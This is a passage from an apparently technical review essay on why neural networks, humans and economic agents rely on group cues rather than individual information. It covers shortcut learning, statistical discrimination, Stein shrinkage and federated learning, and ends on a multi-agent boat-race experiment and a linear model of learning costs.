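In their artificial data, the core feature alone gave the right label 90% of the time. The researchers varied how often the shortcut feature was right and made it more available by multiplying its size in the input. When both features were equally predictive, networks favoured the larger one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they favoured it even if it was less predictive. For example, they were biased towards a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and 64 times as large as the core feature. The bias was larger in deeper networks, and it also grew when the core feature was hidden behind extra nonlinear transformations that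 a network has to undo.

Similarly, when the colours of a circle and a square carried the two features, an image network favoured whichever shape covered more pixels. The researchers then used photographs of landbirds and waterbirds in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds shown against mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour restored some of that accuracy. Correlation alone cannot explain this recovery, since neither change altered the relation between background and label.

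In the experiment where people guessed what aliens were selling, body colour was easier to see than the small name tags, and many aliens shared the same colour. An experiment could separate these two advantages by giving each alien a distinctive body and putting the group cue on the tag.

Scimeca and colleagues offered a related explanation in 2021, based on simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to settle on simple rules. They looked for the smallest network that could learn each cue with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 adjustable settings, size 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000. They also disturbed trained networks and then resumed training. A network that classified by shape tended to drift towards colour, while one that classified by colour returned to colour even after large disturbances.

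Some researchers conclude that simple solutions occupy far more of a network's possible settings than complex ones do. A network could therefore end up with a group rule because there are more ways to implement it, regardless of which rule it learned first. The cue that is learned faster is usually also the one with more implementations, so we can't tell from the network's final preference alone which of the two caused it.

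### Whether to blame the data or the training method

Many accounts attribute shortcut learning to the data because the shortcut improves prediction during training but not later. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) challenged this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* by constructing a case in which the shortcut adds nothing to prediction.

In one experiment, researchers trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. The first input always equalled the label, so it was enough to classify every example correctly. The second, ten times as large, matched the label 90% of the time, and the other 298 were random noise. The model reached 100% accuracy on the training data but scored below 40% on new examples in which the second input matched the label only 10% of the time. After 50,000 passes over the training data, its accuracy on these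 new examples was still not above chance.

Puli and colleagues attribute the shortcut to the margins that training favors. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps making correct answers more confident. On data that a linear model can separate perfectly, it approaches the solution that gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest overall weights. The oversized input needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect, so relying on it keeps the weights small. The model then fits the exceptions through their random noise, which doesn't help with new examples. Puli and colleagues prove that a model with the same margin on every training example would use only the perfect input in this setting. Loss functions that encourage equal margins also reduced shortcut learning in their tests on images and text.

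Fitting exceptions that way would help in the market because the decider meets the same traders again, even though their identity codes are as arbitrary as random noise. A decider that used the label for most traders and the codes for the exceptions would be right about the minority members it knew and wrong only about strangers. Its accuracy would be well above the group baseline, so this mechanism cannot explain a decider that keeps misjudging familiar traders.

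Lim and colleagues replied in 2026 that large margins are not the only cause. As the penalty on large outputs grows, they show, a linear network's decision boundary approaches the one it would learn with squared-error loss, and the shortcut can dominate that boundary too. For clusters at right angles to each other, the final weight on the direction of a cluster is

weight = πd / (σ² + πd²)

where π is the cluster's share of the examples, d is the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² is the average variance within clusters. Take d as 1 and σ² as 0.5. A cluster with 95% of the examples gets a weight of 0.66 and one with 5% gets 0.09. If the variance is only 0.001, both weights are close to 1. The shortcut dominates because the examples are noisy.

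The two results are compatible because the data differ in noise. In Puli and colleagues' data, a model that used only the perfect input would have zero squared-error loss, so minimising that loss would remove the shortcut. The data in the 2026 analysis contain no such noise-free input. The difference in noise also explains an apparent conflict with Hermann and colleagues, who proved that linear networks have no availability bias but assumed small variance within clusters.

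The formula for the final weights supports the learned-first view less than it may seem to, because it describes the linear function with the lowest squared error on the whole distribution, regardless of the order in which a network learned the function's parts. If that function also relies on the larger cluster, a network's reliance on the cluster may be a reasonable response to noisy data.

In the same paper's experiments, changing the loss didn't always help. An image network recognised 93% of waterbirds on water but only 47% of those on land, and overall accuracy was about 82% whether it was trained with the standard loss, squared error or the penalty on large outputs. The network's answers matched a "shortcut label" about 83% of the time, slightly more often than they matched the true label. This is weak evidence, because the researchers designed the shortcut label after looking at the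 network's answers on the test images.

### Random batches and the choice of feature

Gradient descent can calculate each step from all the training examples or from a small random batch of them. Li and colleagues argue that this choice affects which feature the network comes to rely on. Their 2026 analysis borrows from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population when successful ones become more common. In their analysis, each training example is a player, and its strategy is to strengthen either the part of the network that detects the core feature or the part that detects the shortcut. The payoff is the drop in that example's loss.

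The population in the model ends up with the shortcut strategy when every step uses all the examples, but with the core strategy when each step uses a random batch. This is roughly because some batches happen to contain many examples that favour the core feature, so the core strategy can do well on them even while it is rare overall.

The proof makes the strong assumptions that the network already contains separate parts for the two features and that examples switch strategies according to simple rules. The researchers found some support for the first assumption in a network trained on tinted digits. Three of the 32 neurons in its last hidden layer were enough to read off the digit class, and a different neuron was enough to read off the colour.

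In their direct comparison, a network trained on all the examples at once reached 97.10% accuracy on new tinted digits, and one trained in batches of 128 reached 98.06%. Both had reached 100% on the training data. These scores are weak evidence of how much either network relied on colour, because the gap is small and colour still predicted the label in the test. Better evidence comes from their measurements of shortcut bias on conflicting examples, which fell as batches got smaller and rose when the researchers added random noise to the images. Smaller batches also mean more steps per pass over the data, which gives the network more time to learn slow patterns, so a clean comparison would have to keep the number of steps equal.

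### When the first cue is not the final one

A network can learn a cue first and stop relying on it later. With the tinted digits, colour was dominant early in training, but digit class became dominant later. Adding noise to the images kept colour dominant.

A network can also end up relying on a shortcut it learned late. Lim and colleagues trained a network from scratch on pictures in which they had made the birds 40% smaller. It began by calling every bird a landbird, which was right for about 78% of the training pictures. At first it learned the background more slowly than the true labels. By the end, though, its answers mostly followed the background, which matched 95% of the training labels. In this case, how well a cue predicted the labels seems to have mattered more than how quickly the network learned it.

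Earlier training can also change which cue is easy to learn. In another of their experiments, 95% of the cats in the training pictures were dark and 95% of the dogs were bright. A network trained from scratch relied on colour, but one already trained on a large photo collection that included cats and dogs relied more on the animals themselves. Researchers could run a similar test in the market by first training the decider on individual traders without a useful group label, then making the label informative. If the order of learning matters, that decider should stereotype less than one that had the informative label from the start.

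Learning order also gives a reason for the decider to adopt the group pattern in the first place, which the feedback explanation did not. Under the eigenvalue account, accuracy on minority members would slowly recover if the traders never adapted. If the decider instead stayed near the group baseline despite much longer training, there would have to be another explanation, such as a reward signal that had faded before the decider learned the individuals.

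## The view that group averages are the right inference from few observations

A learner that judges people by their group may be right to do so when it has seen each person only once or twice. The group average can then be a better guide than a person's own record, because a short record mostly reflects chance. This view describes a learner that makes the best use of very little data, whereas the explanations based on feedback and on learning order describe learners that could have been more accurate.

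### Statistical discrimination by employers

In the early 1970s, Kenneth Arrow, Edmund Phelps and other economists asked how employers would treat different groups if they couldn't observe workers' productivity directly. This work became the theory of statistical discrimination, in which people use the group label because it improves their predictions. The main alternative is that people have a taste for discrimination, which the textbook chapter *The Economics of Discrimination* describes as a willingness to give up income to avoid certain transactions. In *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, Onuchic (2022) notes that economists have since put much effort into testing these theories in labour, housing and credit markets.

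Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, set out the model that Phelps published in 1972. An employer sees a test score, y, which equals the worker's true skill, q, plus a random error, u. Skill and error are independent and follow normal distributions, and the average skill in the worker's group is α. The best prediction is

predicted skill = (1 − γ)α + γy

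γ = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u))

The weight γ is the reliability of the test. It ranges from 0 for a worthless test, where everyone gets the group mean, to 1 for a perfect test, where the group doesn't matter.

Suppose γ is 0.6 and two candidates both score 70, one from a group that averages 50 and the other from a group that averages 40. The employer should predict 62 for the first and 58 for the second. Each prediction is right on average for people with that score in that group.

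Predictions can also differ when the group averages are the same. If both groups average 50, but the test has a reliability of 0.8 for one and 0.4 for the other, a score of 70 leads to predictions of 66 and 58, and a score of 30 to predictions of 34 and 42. The less reliable test lowers predictions for high scorers and raises them for low scorers. These effects cancel out, so the two groups receive the same average pay. Aigner and Cain therefore deny that the model explains discrimination between groups, which they define as a difference in average pay that average productivity doesn't account for.

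The argument also requires employers to know the group averages. Aigner and Cain expect competition to drive out employers who misjudge them, unless all employers make the same error. That exception applies in Komiyama and Noda's hiring model, where every firm learns from the same records.

### Combining a person's record with the group mean

The same reasoning applies whether the learner has a single test score or many observations. Let τ² be the variance of members' true averages around the group mean, and σ² the variance of one person's behaviour around their own average. If the learner estimates a person's true average from the mean of n independent observations, the average squared error is σ²/n.

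Now let the learner put a weight w on the person's own mean and 1 − w on the group mean. Day-to-day noise is unrelated to how the person differs from the group, so the two sources of error add up:

average squared error = w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ²

A larger w lets in more noise, and a smaller one ignores more of what is distinctive about the person. The error is lowest where its slope with respect to w is zero, which gives wσ²/n = (1 − w)τ² and therefore

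w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

With one observation, this is Phelps's γ. Statisticians call the method partial pooling, or shrinkage, because it pulls each person's estimate towards the group mean. The three possible estimates have these errors:

- group mean: τ²
- person's own mean: σ²/n
- partial pooling: τ²(σ²/n) / (τ² + σ²/n)

Partial pooling has the lowest error when both variances are above zero, but its error is always at least half that of the better of the other two methods.

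### How many observations are enough

The person's own mean becomes more accurate than the group mean when n exceeds σ²/τ². Suppose the traders in a group each bring wood on roughly half of all days. With wood coded as 1 and anything else as 0, σ² is about 0.25. If their long-run rates typically differ from the group's rate by 10 percentage points, τ² is 0.01, and a trader's own mean becomes more accurate after about 25 observations of that trader.

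| Observations per trader | Error of group mean | Error of own mean | Weight on own mean | Error of partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.2500 | 4% | 0.0096 |
| 5 | 0.0100 | 0.0500 | 17% | 0.0083 |
| 25 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 50% | 0.0050 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 80% | 0.0020 |
| 400 | 0.0100 | 0.0006 | 94% | 0.0006 |

If the learner can make only 3,000 observations in all, it has 3,000/N for each of N traders. The group mean is more accurate than separate averages when N exceeds 120. With 300 traders, the learner has only ten observations of each, and separate averages have two and a half times the error of the group mean. The break-even point is still 120 traders if the learner has to estimate the group mean from the same 3,000 observations.

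The answer is very different if the members of a group differ sharply. In the earlier group with two wood sellers for every stone seller, suppose each trader brings their usual good on nine days in ten. Then τ² is about 0.14, σ² is 0.09, and the break-even point is below one observation. A learner should give a stranger a 63% chance of bringing wood. After seeing that trader bring stone once, it should lower that chance to 25% and guess stone next time.

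### Stein's result and the baseball players

The formula for w assumes that the learner knows both variances. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein published an estimator that works out how far to shrink from the data themselves. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, explain it for k people, where k is at least three and every person's observed mean has a noise variance of 1. The learner starts with a guess for each person and calculates

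estimate = guess + (1 − (k − 2)/S) × (observed mean − guess)

where S is the sum of the squared distances between the observed means and the guesses. The fraction (k − 2)/S estimates the weight that belongs on the guess. If the observed means scatter only about as much as noise would make them, S is close to k and the estimates move most of the way to the guesses.

Stein showed that shrinkage lowers the expected total squared error whatever the true values are, even if the people do not resemble one another and the guesses are poor. Poor guesses, however, lower it only slightly. For 18 people, the observed means have an expected total error of 18. Shrinkage lowers this to 2 if every guess is exactly right. If the squared distances between the guesses and the true values add up to 1,600, the theoretical bound on the error is about 17.8. A lower total error is therefore not evidence that the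 people form a meaningful group.

Efron and Morris tested the method on 18 major league baseball players. They used each player's batting average (the share of at-bats that produced a hit) over his first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of the season. After they transformed the averages to make the noise nearly equal for all players, the method gave 79% of the weight to the group mean and 21% to the player's own record.

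| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberto Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| Frank Howard | .356 | .281 | .276 |
| Ellie Rodriguez | .222 | .254 | .226 |
| Thurman Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |

On the transformed scale, the players' own averages had a total squared error of 17.56, and the shrunken estimates had 5.01. Most of this improvement came from the group mean, since predicting it for every player would have given an error of about 5.7, calculated from the published figures. The weights imply that a player's own average would become a better guide than the group mean after about 170 at-bats, although this estimate is rough because it comes from 18 players.

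Shrinkage improved the prediction for 15 players and worsened it for three, including Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had deliberately chosen as an unusually good hitter. His own average was 54 points (thousandths) too high, and the shrunken estimate was 56 too low. Shrinkage lowers the total expected squared error across k people, but it can raise the expected squared error for one atypical person to about k/4 times that of their own average, or 4.6 times with 18 people.

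One remedy is to limit how far an estimate can move from the person's own record. With one such limit, the prediction for Clemente was .351, and the worst possible expected error for any one player fell from 4.60 to 1.52 times the expected error of using his own average. In these data, however, the total error was higher than with full shrinkage, and so was the largest single error, which was for Munson. Efron and Morris also point out that Clemente's performance in earlier years had already shown how good he was. A learner with that information would have had no reason to treat him as a typical player with 45 at-bats.

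The right amount of shrinkage also differs between members of the same group if the learner knows more about some of them. Efron and Morris applied an extended version of the method to infection rates for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic disease, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest observed rate was 29% above its expected rate, but its figure was very noisy, and the method reduced the excess to 3.5%. The next city was 21% above its expected rate, but its figure was much more precise, so the method reduced the excess only to 19%.

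### One shared model or many separate ones

Machine learning engineers face the same choice in federated learning, where many clients, such as phones, help to train a model without sending their raw data to a central server. They can train one shared model, or let each client train a separate model on its own data. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, worked out when each option is best. Suppose that there are N clients with n observations each, and let R² measure how far the clients' ideal model settings lie from their common average. Leaving out constant factors, the guaranteed limits on the error are

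shared model: 1/(Nn) + R²

separate models: 1/n

The researchers prove that either the shared model or separate models are always minimax optimal, meaning that no other method can reduce the worst-case error by more than a constant factor. The shared model is optimal if R² is below about 1/n, and separate models are optimal if it is above. This is the same comparison as between τ² and σ²/n, with the noise treated as a constant. An engineer who doesn't know R² can train both kinds of model and keep whichever does better on test data.

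The theorem is compatible with the formula for partial pooling, which always favours a mixture, because a mixture of the two averages can at most halve the error of the better one, and the theorem does not account for factors of that size. Chen and colleagues warn that constants matter in practice and that more sophisticated methods may do better. They also analysed a mixture, in which a penalty pulls each client's settings towards shared ones, but could not prove that it was optimal for intermediate values of R².

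Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Statistical Accuracy-Communication Trade-off in Personalized Federated Learning with Minimax Guarantees*, closed this gap. They proved that with a suitable penalty, the error of each client's model is at most of the order of

1/(Nn) + min(R², 1/n)

which matches the theoretical lower limit. The penalty should be strong when R² is below 1/n and weak when it is above. Both proofs assume that the loss has a single lowest point, like a bowl, which is not generally true of neural networks. Yu and colleagues report that their results also held in experiments with image networks.

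A good average across clients can hide a poor result for an unusual one. *Decision-Focused Federated Learning Under Heterogeneous Objectives and Constraints* (2026) therefore lets each client choose its own mixture. Each client sets aside a fifth of its data to compare weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. The choice can be unreliable if this sample is small or unrepresentative, and the risk is greatest for the clients with the shortest records, which most need help from the others.

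Another compromise is to train a few shared models for many clients. *Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) divides the resulting error into a part that depends on how much the clients differ and a part that comes from limited data. The equivalent for people would be to split a broad group into several more uniform ones. This lowers τ², the variance among individuals within a group, but leaves fewer observations for estimating each group's mean.

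In *Personalized Federated Vector Autoregression with Personalization Diversity* (2026), each client's model has a shared part and a personal part. Pooling data across clients makes the shared part more accurate, but the statistical error in the personal part still depends on how much data that client has. Likewise, a learner can find out what is typical of traders by watching any of them, but has to watch a particular trader to learn how that trader differs.

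### How the weight should change with experience

Partial pooling makes the testable prediction that a learner's reliance on the group should fall along a known curve as it gains experience of an individual. In the example with a break-even point of 25, a learner should put 94% of the weight on a trader's own record after 400 observations of that trader. A learner that still answers almost entirely by group at that point is not partially pooling.

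In the larger populations of Gelpí and colleagues' simulated market, the statistical argument justifies the decider's early guesses but not the ones it made after long experience. The traders had strong specialisms, so a few meetings should have been enough to tell a wood seller from a stone seller. Yet the decider, which could learn 300 traders individually, kept misjudging minority members who probably still sold mostly what they were skilled at. The argument fits the human participants better, since most of their guesses were about aliens they had never met.

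A learner could have good reasons to shift its weight toward individual records more slowly than the curve. It may underestimate how much the members of a group differ. If it takes τ² to be 0.001 instead of 0.01, its break-even point rises from 25 observations to 250, and after 100 observations it gives the person's own record a weight of 29% instead of 80%, though that weight still rises with more observations. People may also change, making old observations uninformative. If only a trader's last ten visits are relevant, the weight in the original example stays at 29% however long the learner watches. To show that a learner is neglecting individual information, researchers therefore need to know how stable people's behaviour is as well as how often the learner has observed them.

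### The objection to judging people by their group

Aigner and Cain quote the economists Francine Blau and Carol Jusenius, who count stereotyping as discrimination even if the employer is right about the group's average. Blau and Jusenius object to assuming that a person matches the average, so a more accurate average would not resolve their objection.

Aigner and Cain reply that some errors about individuals are unavoidable because employers never have perfect information. They also question where a person's own characteristics end and group characteristics begin. Even an employer who uses a test score, which seems to belong to the individual, is relying on what is usually true of people with that score.

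Even so, predictions that are correct on average for each group consistently undervalue its most skilled members. This undervaluation is greater in lower-scoring groups. With a reliability of 0.6, workers whose true skill is 70 receive an average prediction of 62 if their group averages 50, and 58 if it averages 40. The formula minimises squared error across everyone, but whether that justifies the loss to these workers is a moral question.

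## The view that limited memory and attention favour group cues

Partial pooling gives the right weight for a person's record, but it ignores the memory and attention needed to keep and consult that record. To treat people as individuals, a learner has to notice what each one does, connect it with the right face or name, and recall it at the next meeting. A learner with limited memory or attention may do better to rely on a group cue that is always visible, even if it has seen enough of each person to judge them individually.

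### Stereotypes as a way of saving effort

The journalist Walter Lippmann suggested in the 1920s that stereotypes save effort, but psychologists didn't begin to test the idea until decades later. In *A Continuum of Impression Formation, from Category-Based to Individuating Processes*, Fiske and Neuberg (1990) proposed that impressions range from those based mainly on a person's category to those based mainly on the person's particular attributes. A passenger might see a bus driver only as a bus driver, but judge a new colleague by what she says and does.

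The best-known experiments gave people two tasks at once. In *Stereotypes as energy-saving devices* (Macrae, Bodenhausen and colleagues, 1994), participants formed impressions of several people while following a prose passage. They did better on the passage when the people came with stereotype labels, as if the labels had freed some attention. The effect also appeared when the labels flashed too quickly for participants to notice, and when the second task measured reaction times.

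The first of these results may not be reliable. In an undergraduate thesis, *Do Stereotypes Simplify Cognitive Processing?*, Henesy (2021) repeated that study with similar materials and found no benefit from the labels. One thesis is weak evidence against a published finding, and the theory doesn't depend on that experiment alone. Other psychologists have found that people rely more on stereotypes when they have less mental capacity, for example because they are physically tired.

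Even if stereotypes save effort, people may use them for another reason. In *An Examination of Resource-Based and Fit-Based Theories of Stereotyping Under Cognitive Load*, Nolan, Haslam and colleagues compare the effort-saving account with one based on fit, in which people use a category when it matches the differences they see.

### Models that put a price on remembering individuals

If individuation takes effort, its price should affect how many people a learner treats as individuals. Stewart and Raihani (2023), in *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping*, worked this out for a population whose members copy successful behaviour. Players repeatedly decide whether to pay a cost so that a partner receives a larger benefit. Each player knows some people individually, which the model calls a social circle, and sorts everyone else into groups. With someone in the circle, the player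 responds to that person's own past behaviour. With anyone else, the player responds to the group:

chance of cooperating = r + s × k/n

Here k is the number of the group's n members who cooperated in the last round, r is the player's basic willingness to cooperate, and s sets how strongly the player responds to the group's record.

Remembering whether each of 30 people cooperated takes 30 bits of storage, but remembering only how many did takes about five. The model reduces players' payoffs according to how much information they store, scaled by a parameter for cognitive cost. When the benefit of cooperation is five times its cost, the best arrangement depends on that parameter as follows.

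| Cognitive cost | Best arrangement |
|---|---|
| Below 0.0001 | Every "group" contains one person, so there is no real stereotyping |
| 0.0001 to 0.5 | Social circles shrink and groups become broader as the cost rises |
| Above 0.5 | Social circles disappear and players judge everyone by broad groups |

Judging by groups makes cooperation fragile, because one uncooperative member makes outsiders less willing to help the whole group. At the same five-to-one ratio, players remain more likely than not to help group members only if they deal with no more than about ten people from each group. At twenty to one, the limit is about 50 people.

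The model is built on the assumption that remembering individuals is a burden, so it is not evidence that the burden exists. Its scale for that burden has no equivalent in human memory or in a neural network, so neither can be placed in the table. More stereotyping doesn't have to mean that the burden has grown. Stereotyping also increases when cooperation becomes more valuable, because cooperation then survives more easily among people who judge each other by group.

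Stereotyping can also persist after information about individuals becomes easier to get. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024) models people who decide whether to help someone based on reputation. Looking up an individual's reputation lowers a person's payoff, while using the group's reputation, which comes from watching one random member, does not. In one version, helping takes 1 from the helper's payoff and adds 3 to the recipient's. As the loss from looking up individuals shrinks, a population that relies on stereotypes keeps relying on them until the loss reaches about 0.35. The share of decisions based on stereotypes then drops from about 85% to zero. At somewhat larger losses, a population that had started with individual reputations would have kept using them, so the current loss alone does not determine which kind of reputation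 people use.

This model also has feedback similar to that in the simulated market. When others judge people by a random member of their group, a person's own good behaviour does little to improve their reputation. Players who never help anyone can then take over.

### Four ways to choose a partner

Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, combined a mathematical model with an experiment on neural networks to study how the ability to process information affects statistical discrimination. In the model, a player chooses partners for k rounds of a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best if they cooperate but a player who cooperates alone does worst. The player earns R when both cooperate and S when only the player cooperates. Players have visible colours, and ρ is the chance that a partner chosen by colour will cooperate.

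The researchers compared four policies, ordered by how much information each one uses. The last column gives the payoffs for k = 8, ρ = 0.5, R = 3 and S = 0.

| Policy | How the player chooses | Payoff over k rounds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual unconditional | By colour only, and cooperates whatever the partner does | k(ρR + (1 − ρ)S) | 12 |
| Visual reciprocator | By colour, but keeps a partner who cooperates and replaces one who does not | kR − ((1 − ρ)/ρ)(1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ)(R − S) | 21.0 |
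| Aware reciprocator | By colour in the first round, while watching everyone, then only known cooperators | (k − 1)R + ρR + (1 − ρ)S | 22.5 |
| Omniscient | Knows from the start who cooperates | kR | 24 |

The visual unconditional player gets a cooperative partner half the time, so it earns 1.5 points per round on average. The visual reciprocator loses R − S, or 3 points, for each bad partner it meets before its first good one. It meets one such partner on average, since (1 − ρ)/ρ is 1. The factor after (1 − ρ)/ρ allows for the small chance that all eight rounds pass without a good partner. The aware reciprocator can be wrong only in the first round, so it loses 1.5 points on average.

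Remembering a single good partner therefore adds 9 of the 12 points that separate the least informed player from the best informed. Memory helps much less in a short game. With two rounds, the four payoffs are 3, 3.75, 4.5 and 6, so remembering a good partner adds only 0.75.

A learner also gains less from remembering individuals when it trains among players whose colour usually reveals their behaviour. If ρ is 0.9, the visual unconditional player earns 21.6 points over eight rounds and the visual reciprocator earns 23.7, only about 2 points more.

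### The boat race

The experiment turned this model into a simple video game. Six players, each purple or teal, cross a river several times to reach apples worth one point each. Each boat has two seats and needs two rowers. Players cooperate by paddling, and if both paddle, the boat moves one cell every three time steps. A player can also flail, which moves the boat in only 10% of attempts and takes half a point from a partner who is paddling.

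Before each race, the players have 65 time steps to walk around and choose a boat, and therefore a partner. Each player's colour, the group cue, is easy to see. Each player also wears a badge that identifies it individually for one episode of two or eight races. The badge is a 2 × 2 pattern of dark or light pixels in the middle of the player's 16 × 16 image. It is useful only to a learner that remembers how its wearer rowed.

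The researchers first trained bots that almost always paddled or almost always flailed, then stopped them from learning. They assembled these bots into 11 communities of 20, each with ten purple and ten teal bots, and with ten paddlers and ten flailers. The number of purple paddlers ranged from zero to ten across the communities. Colour was unrelated to behaviour when five of the paddlers were purple, and predicted it perfectly when none or all ten were.

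Each new learner trained with bots from one community, five at a time, for 1.5 billion time steps. Some learners had a recurrent memory, a part of the network that carries information from one time step to the next. The others responded only to the current picture, so they had no record of which bots had paddled in earlier races. The researchers used two training algorithms, A3C and the more advanced V-MPO. They tested every learner in 50 episodes with unfamiliar bots whose colour was unrelated to how they rowed.

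To measure the learners' choices, the researchers counted their partners of each kind and calculated a discrimination index:

index = |purple paddlers − teal paddlers| + |purple flailers − teal flailers| − |purple paddlers − purple flailers| − |teal paddlers − teal flailers|

Suppose a learner has 50 partners. If it always chooses purple, and half of its partners are paddlers, the index is 25 + 25 − 0 − 0, or 50. If it always chooses paddlers, and half of them are purple, the index is −50. In practice the preferred kind of partner is sometimes unavailable, so a learner that chooses strictly by colour should score between 28 and 48, and one that chooses strictly by behaviour should score between −48 and −28. A learner that chooses at random should score between −10 and 10.

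### Memory made only a small difference

| Recurrent memory | Races per episode | Index in first race | Index in last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| No | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Yes | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| Yes | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Only the learners with memory relied less on colour in the last race than in the first, which is the direction the limited-memory view predicts. But with eight races, the index fell by only 2.2 points, whereas a switch to choosing by behaviour would have lowered it by at least 35. Eight races were enough for the learners to try all five other players and still return to a good one, and Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues had expected those with memory to do something like this. Instead, they found that all the learners behaved more like the visual unconditional player than like even the visual reciprocator.

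The final index of 4.6 lies in the range for random choice, so it does not mean that these learners judged others fairly well. It also seems to be an average over all the training communities. Learners from strongly biased communities chose by colour much more consistently, sometimes almost as consistently as the game allowed.

The effect of longer episodes is harder to attribute to memory. Learners trained on eight races had a much lower index than those trained on two, but the difference was already there in the first race, before they had seen anyone row. Learners without memory also showed the difference, with an index of 8.7 after training on eight races and 17.8 after training on two. Longer episodes must therefore have reduced reliance on colour partly through something other than memory of individuals.

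### Why reliance on colour grew gradually

The mathematical model predicts a sharp threshold. If 60% of purple players paddle but only 40% of teal players do, a learner that knows nothing else should always choose purple, which gives it a good partner 60% of the time. Choosing purple only 60% of the time would lower that to 52%. Even a slight correlation should therefore produce a complete preference. In the experiment, however, the index rose roughly in a straight line as the correlation in the training community became stronger.

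Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues explain this as bet-hedging. Each episode includes only five of the 20 bots, so its purple players may be worse partners than its teal ones, even if purple players are better overall. A learner that sometimes chooses teal protects itself against such episodes.

This explanation seems incomplete. A learner that cannot tell which kind of episode it is in earns the most on average by always choosing purple. Hedging would make its rewards steadier, but these algorithms mainly train for a high average. How the networks learn may better explain the gradual response. A weak correlation gives them only a weak, noisy training signal towards one colour, and the usual form of A3C also rewards some variety in a learner's choices. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

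A memory limit does not predict the straight line either, because the learners' memory was the same in every community. But the fit account from psychology does predict that people use a category more when it matches behaviour better. The gradual response also matters in practice, because partly reducing the correlation in the training community made learners rely less on colour. Under the threshold rule, a partial reduction would have made no difference.

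### Whether memory or training was the limit

The learners with memory had far more storage than the task required. Four dark or light pixels make 16 possible badges, so remembering one good partner takes four bits. Remembering all five other players and how each rowed takes 25 bits at most. The recurrent memory held 128 numbers at a time.

Learners from strongly biased communities were good at finding partners of their preferred colour, so they could presumably have found a particular badge if they had learned to look for it.

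The training procedure is a more likely limit. A race lasts 300 time steps, but the researchers trained the recurrent memory on stretches of only 100. The algorithm can directly reinforce storing a piece of information only if that information becomes useful within the same stretch. Information about a partner's rowing often becomes useful at the next choice of partner, which can be more than 100 steps later. The memory could have held a badge for that long, but training would seldom have reinforced storing it. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and they did not test it by training on longer stretches.

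Biased training communities may have made the problem worse, because memory adds little to the payoff when colour is a good guide, but they cannot fully explain it. No learner from any community had a strongly negative index, even where colour was unrelated to behaviour during training and so gave no useful group cue to distract from the badges. The learners therefore had difficulty with individual information itself. Part of the difficulty may have been seeing the badge, which is much smaller than the coloured body.

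The learners may also have had difficulty noticing how their partners rowed. The researchers report that learners tended to flail or stop rowing when paired with a flailer. But in the first race, for learners with memory, the correlation between their flailing and their partner's was only 0.07 for A3C and 0.06 for V-MPO, compared with 0.26 and 0.21 for learners without memory. Learners that responded so little to a partner's behaviour may have had nothing useful to remember about that partner.

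These results do not conflict with those from the simulated market, where the decider learned 300 traders whose identity codes stayed the same throughout training. In the boat race, the badges changed with every episode, so a learner could not memorise particular badges during training and had to learn the general skill of remembering who had done what.

Comparing learners with and without memory is also a limited test of the idea that memory takes substantial resources, because a learner without recurrent memory cannot use individual information from earlier races, however valuable it may be. A better test would vary the size of learners' memories and keep the training the same. Larger memories should reduce reliance on colour if storage is the limit. If training is the limit, longer training stretches should reduce that reliance at the same memory size. Making the badges larger would show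 how much poor visibility contributes to the reliance on colour.

Unequal treatment of groups can arise even when learners don't need to remember anyone. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated 45 agents from one group and five from another. Whenever two agents met, the one deciding whether to help could see the other's individual reputation, good or bad, and whether the two belonged to the same group. It had to learn only what to do in each of the four combinations.

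The result depended on the rules for assigning reputations. Under one rule, agents gained a good reputation by helping a good agent or refusing to help a bad one, and a bad reputation otherwise. Agents then learned to cooperate widely, and both groups received similar payoffs. When that rule applied only within groups, and any help between groups earned a good reputation, the population often settled into a state where cooperation benefited only the larger group. Individual information was freely available in both cases, so limited memory cannot explain the difference.

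## How the cost of learning individuals grows with the population

A network that learns 600 people does more work than one that learns 30, but how much more depends on the unit of work. There are three costs to keep apart:

- Training examples are all the observations that the learner processes, whoever they concern.
- Passes, also called exposures, are the observations of each individual.
- Stored parameters are the adjustable settings that hold what the learner knows afterwards.

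If a learner needs 20 observations of each person, it needs 600 training examples for 30 people and 12,000 for 600 people, but 20 passes through the population in both cases. Among the explanations for relying on groups, the statistical argument is about a shortage of passes, the learned-first view is about how many training examples go by before individual learning catches up, and the limited-memory view is about storage.

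### A linear model with groups and individuals

A simple calculation illustrates the difference. It does not describe any particular experiment. Suppose there are G groups of M members each, so that N = GM, and that the model adds a group weight to an individual weight:

prediction for a person = weight of their group + weight of that person

Each training step picks one person at random and adjusts both weights to reduce the error for that person. The adjustment is proportional to the error and to a step size η. On average, this is gradient descent on half the mean squared error.

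Any one person appears in one step out of N, so their own weight corrects their error at a rate of 1/N. The group weight moves whenever any of the M members appears, which adds M/N to the rate at which the error in the group's mean shrinks. It does nothing for the differences between members, because it shifts all their predictions equally. Therefore

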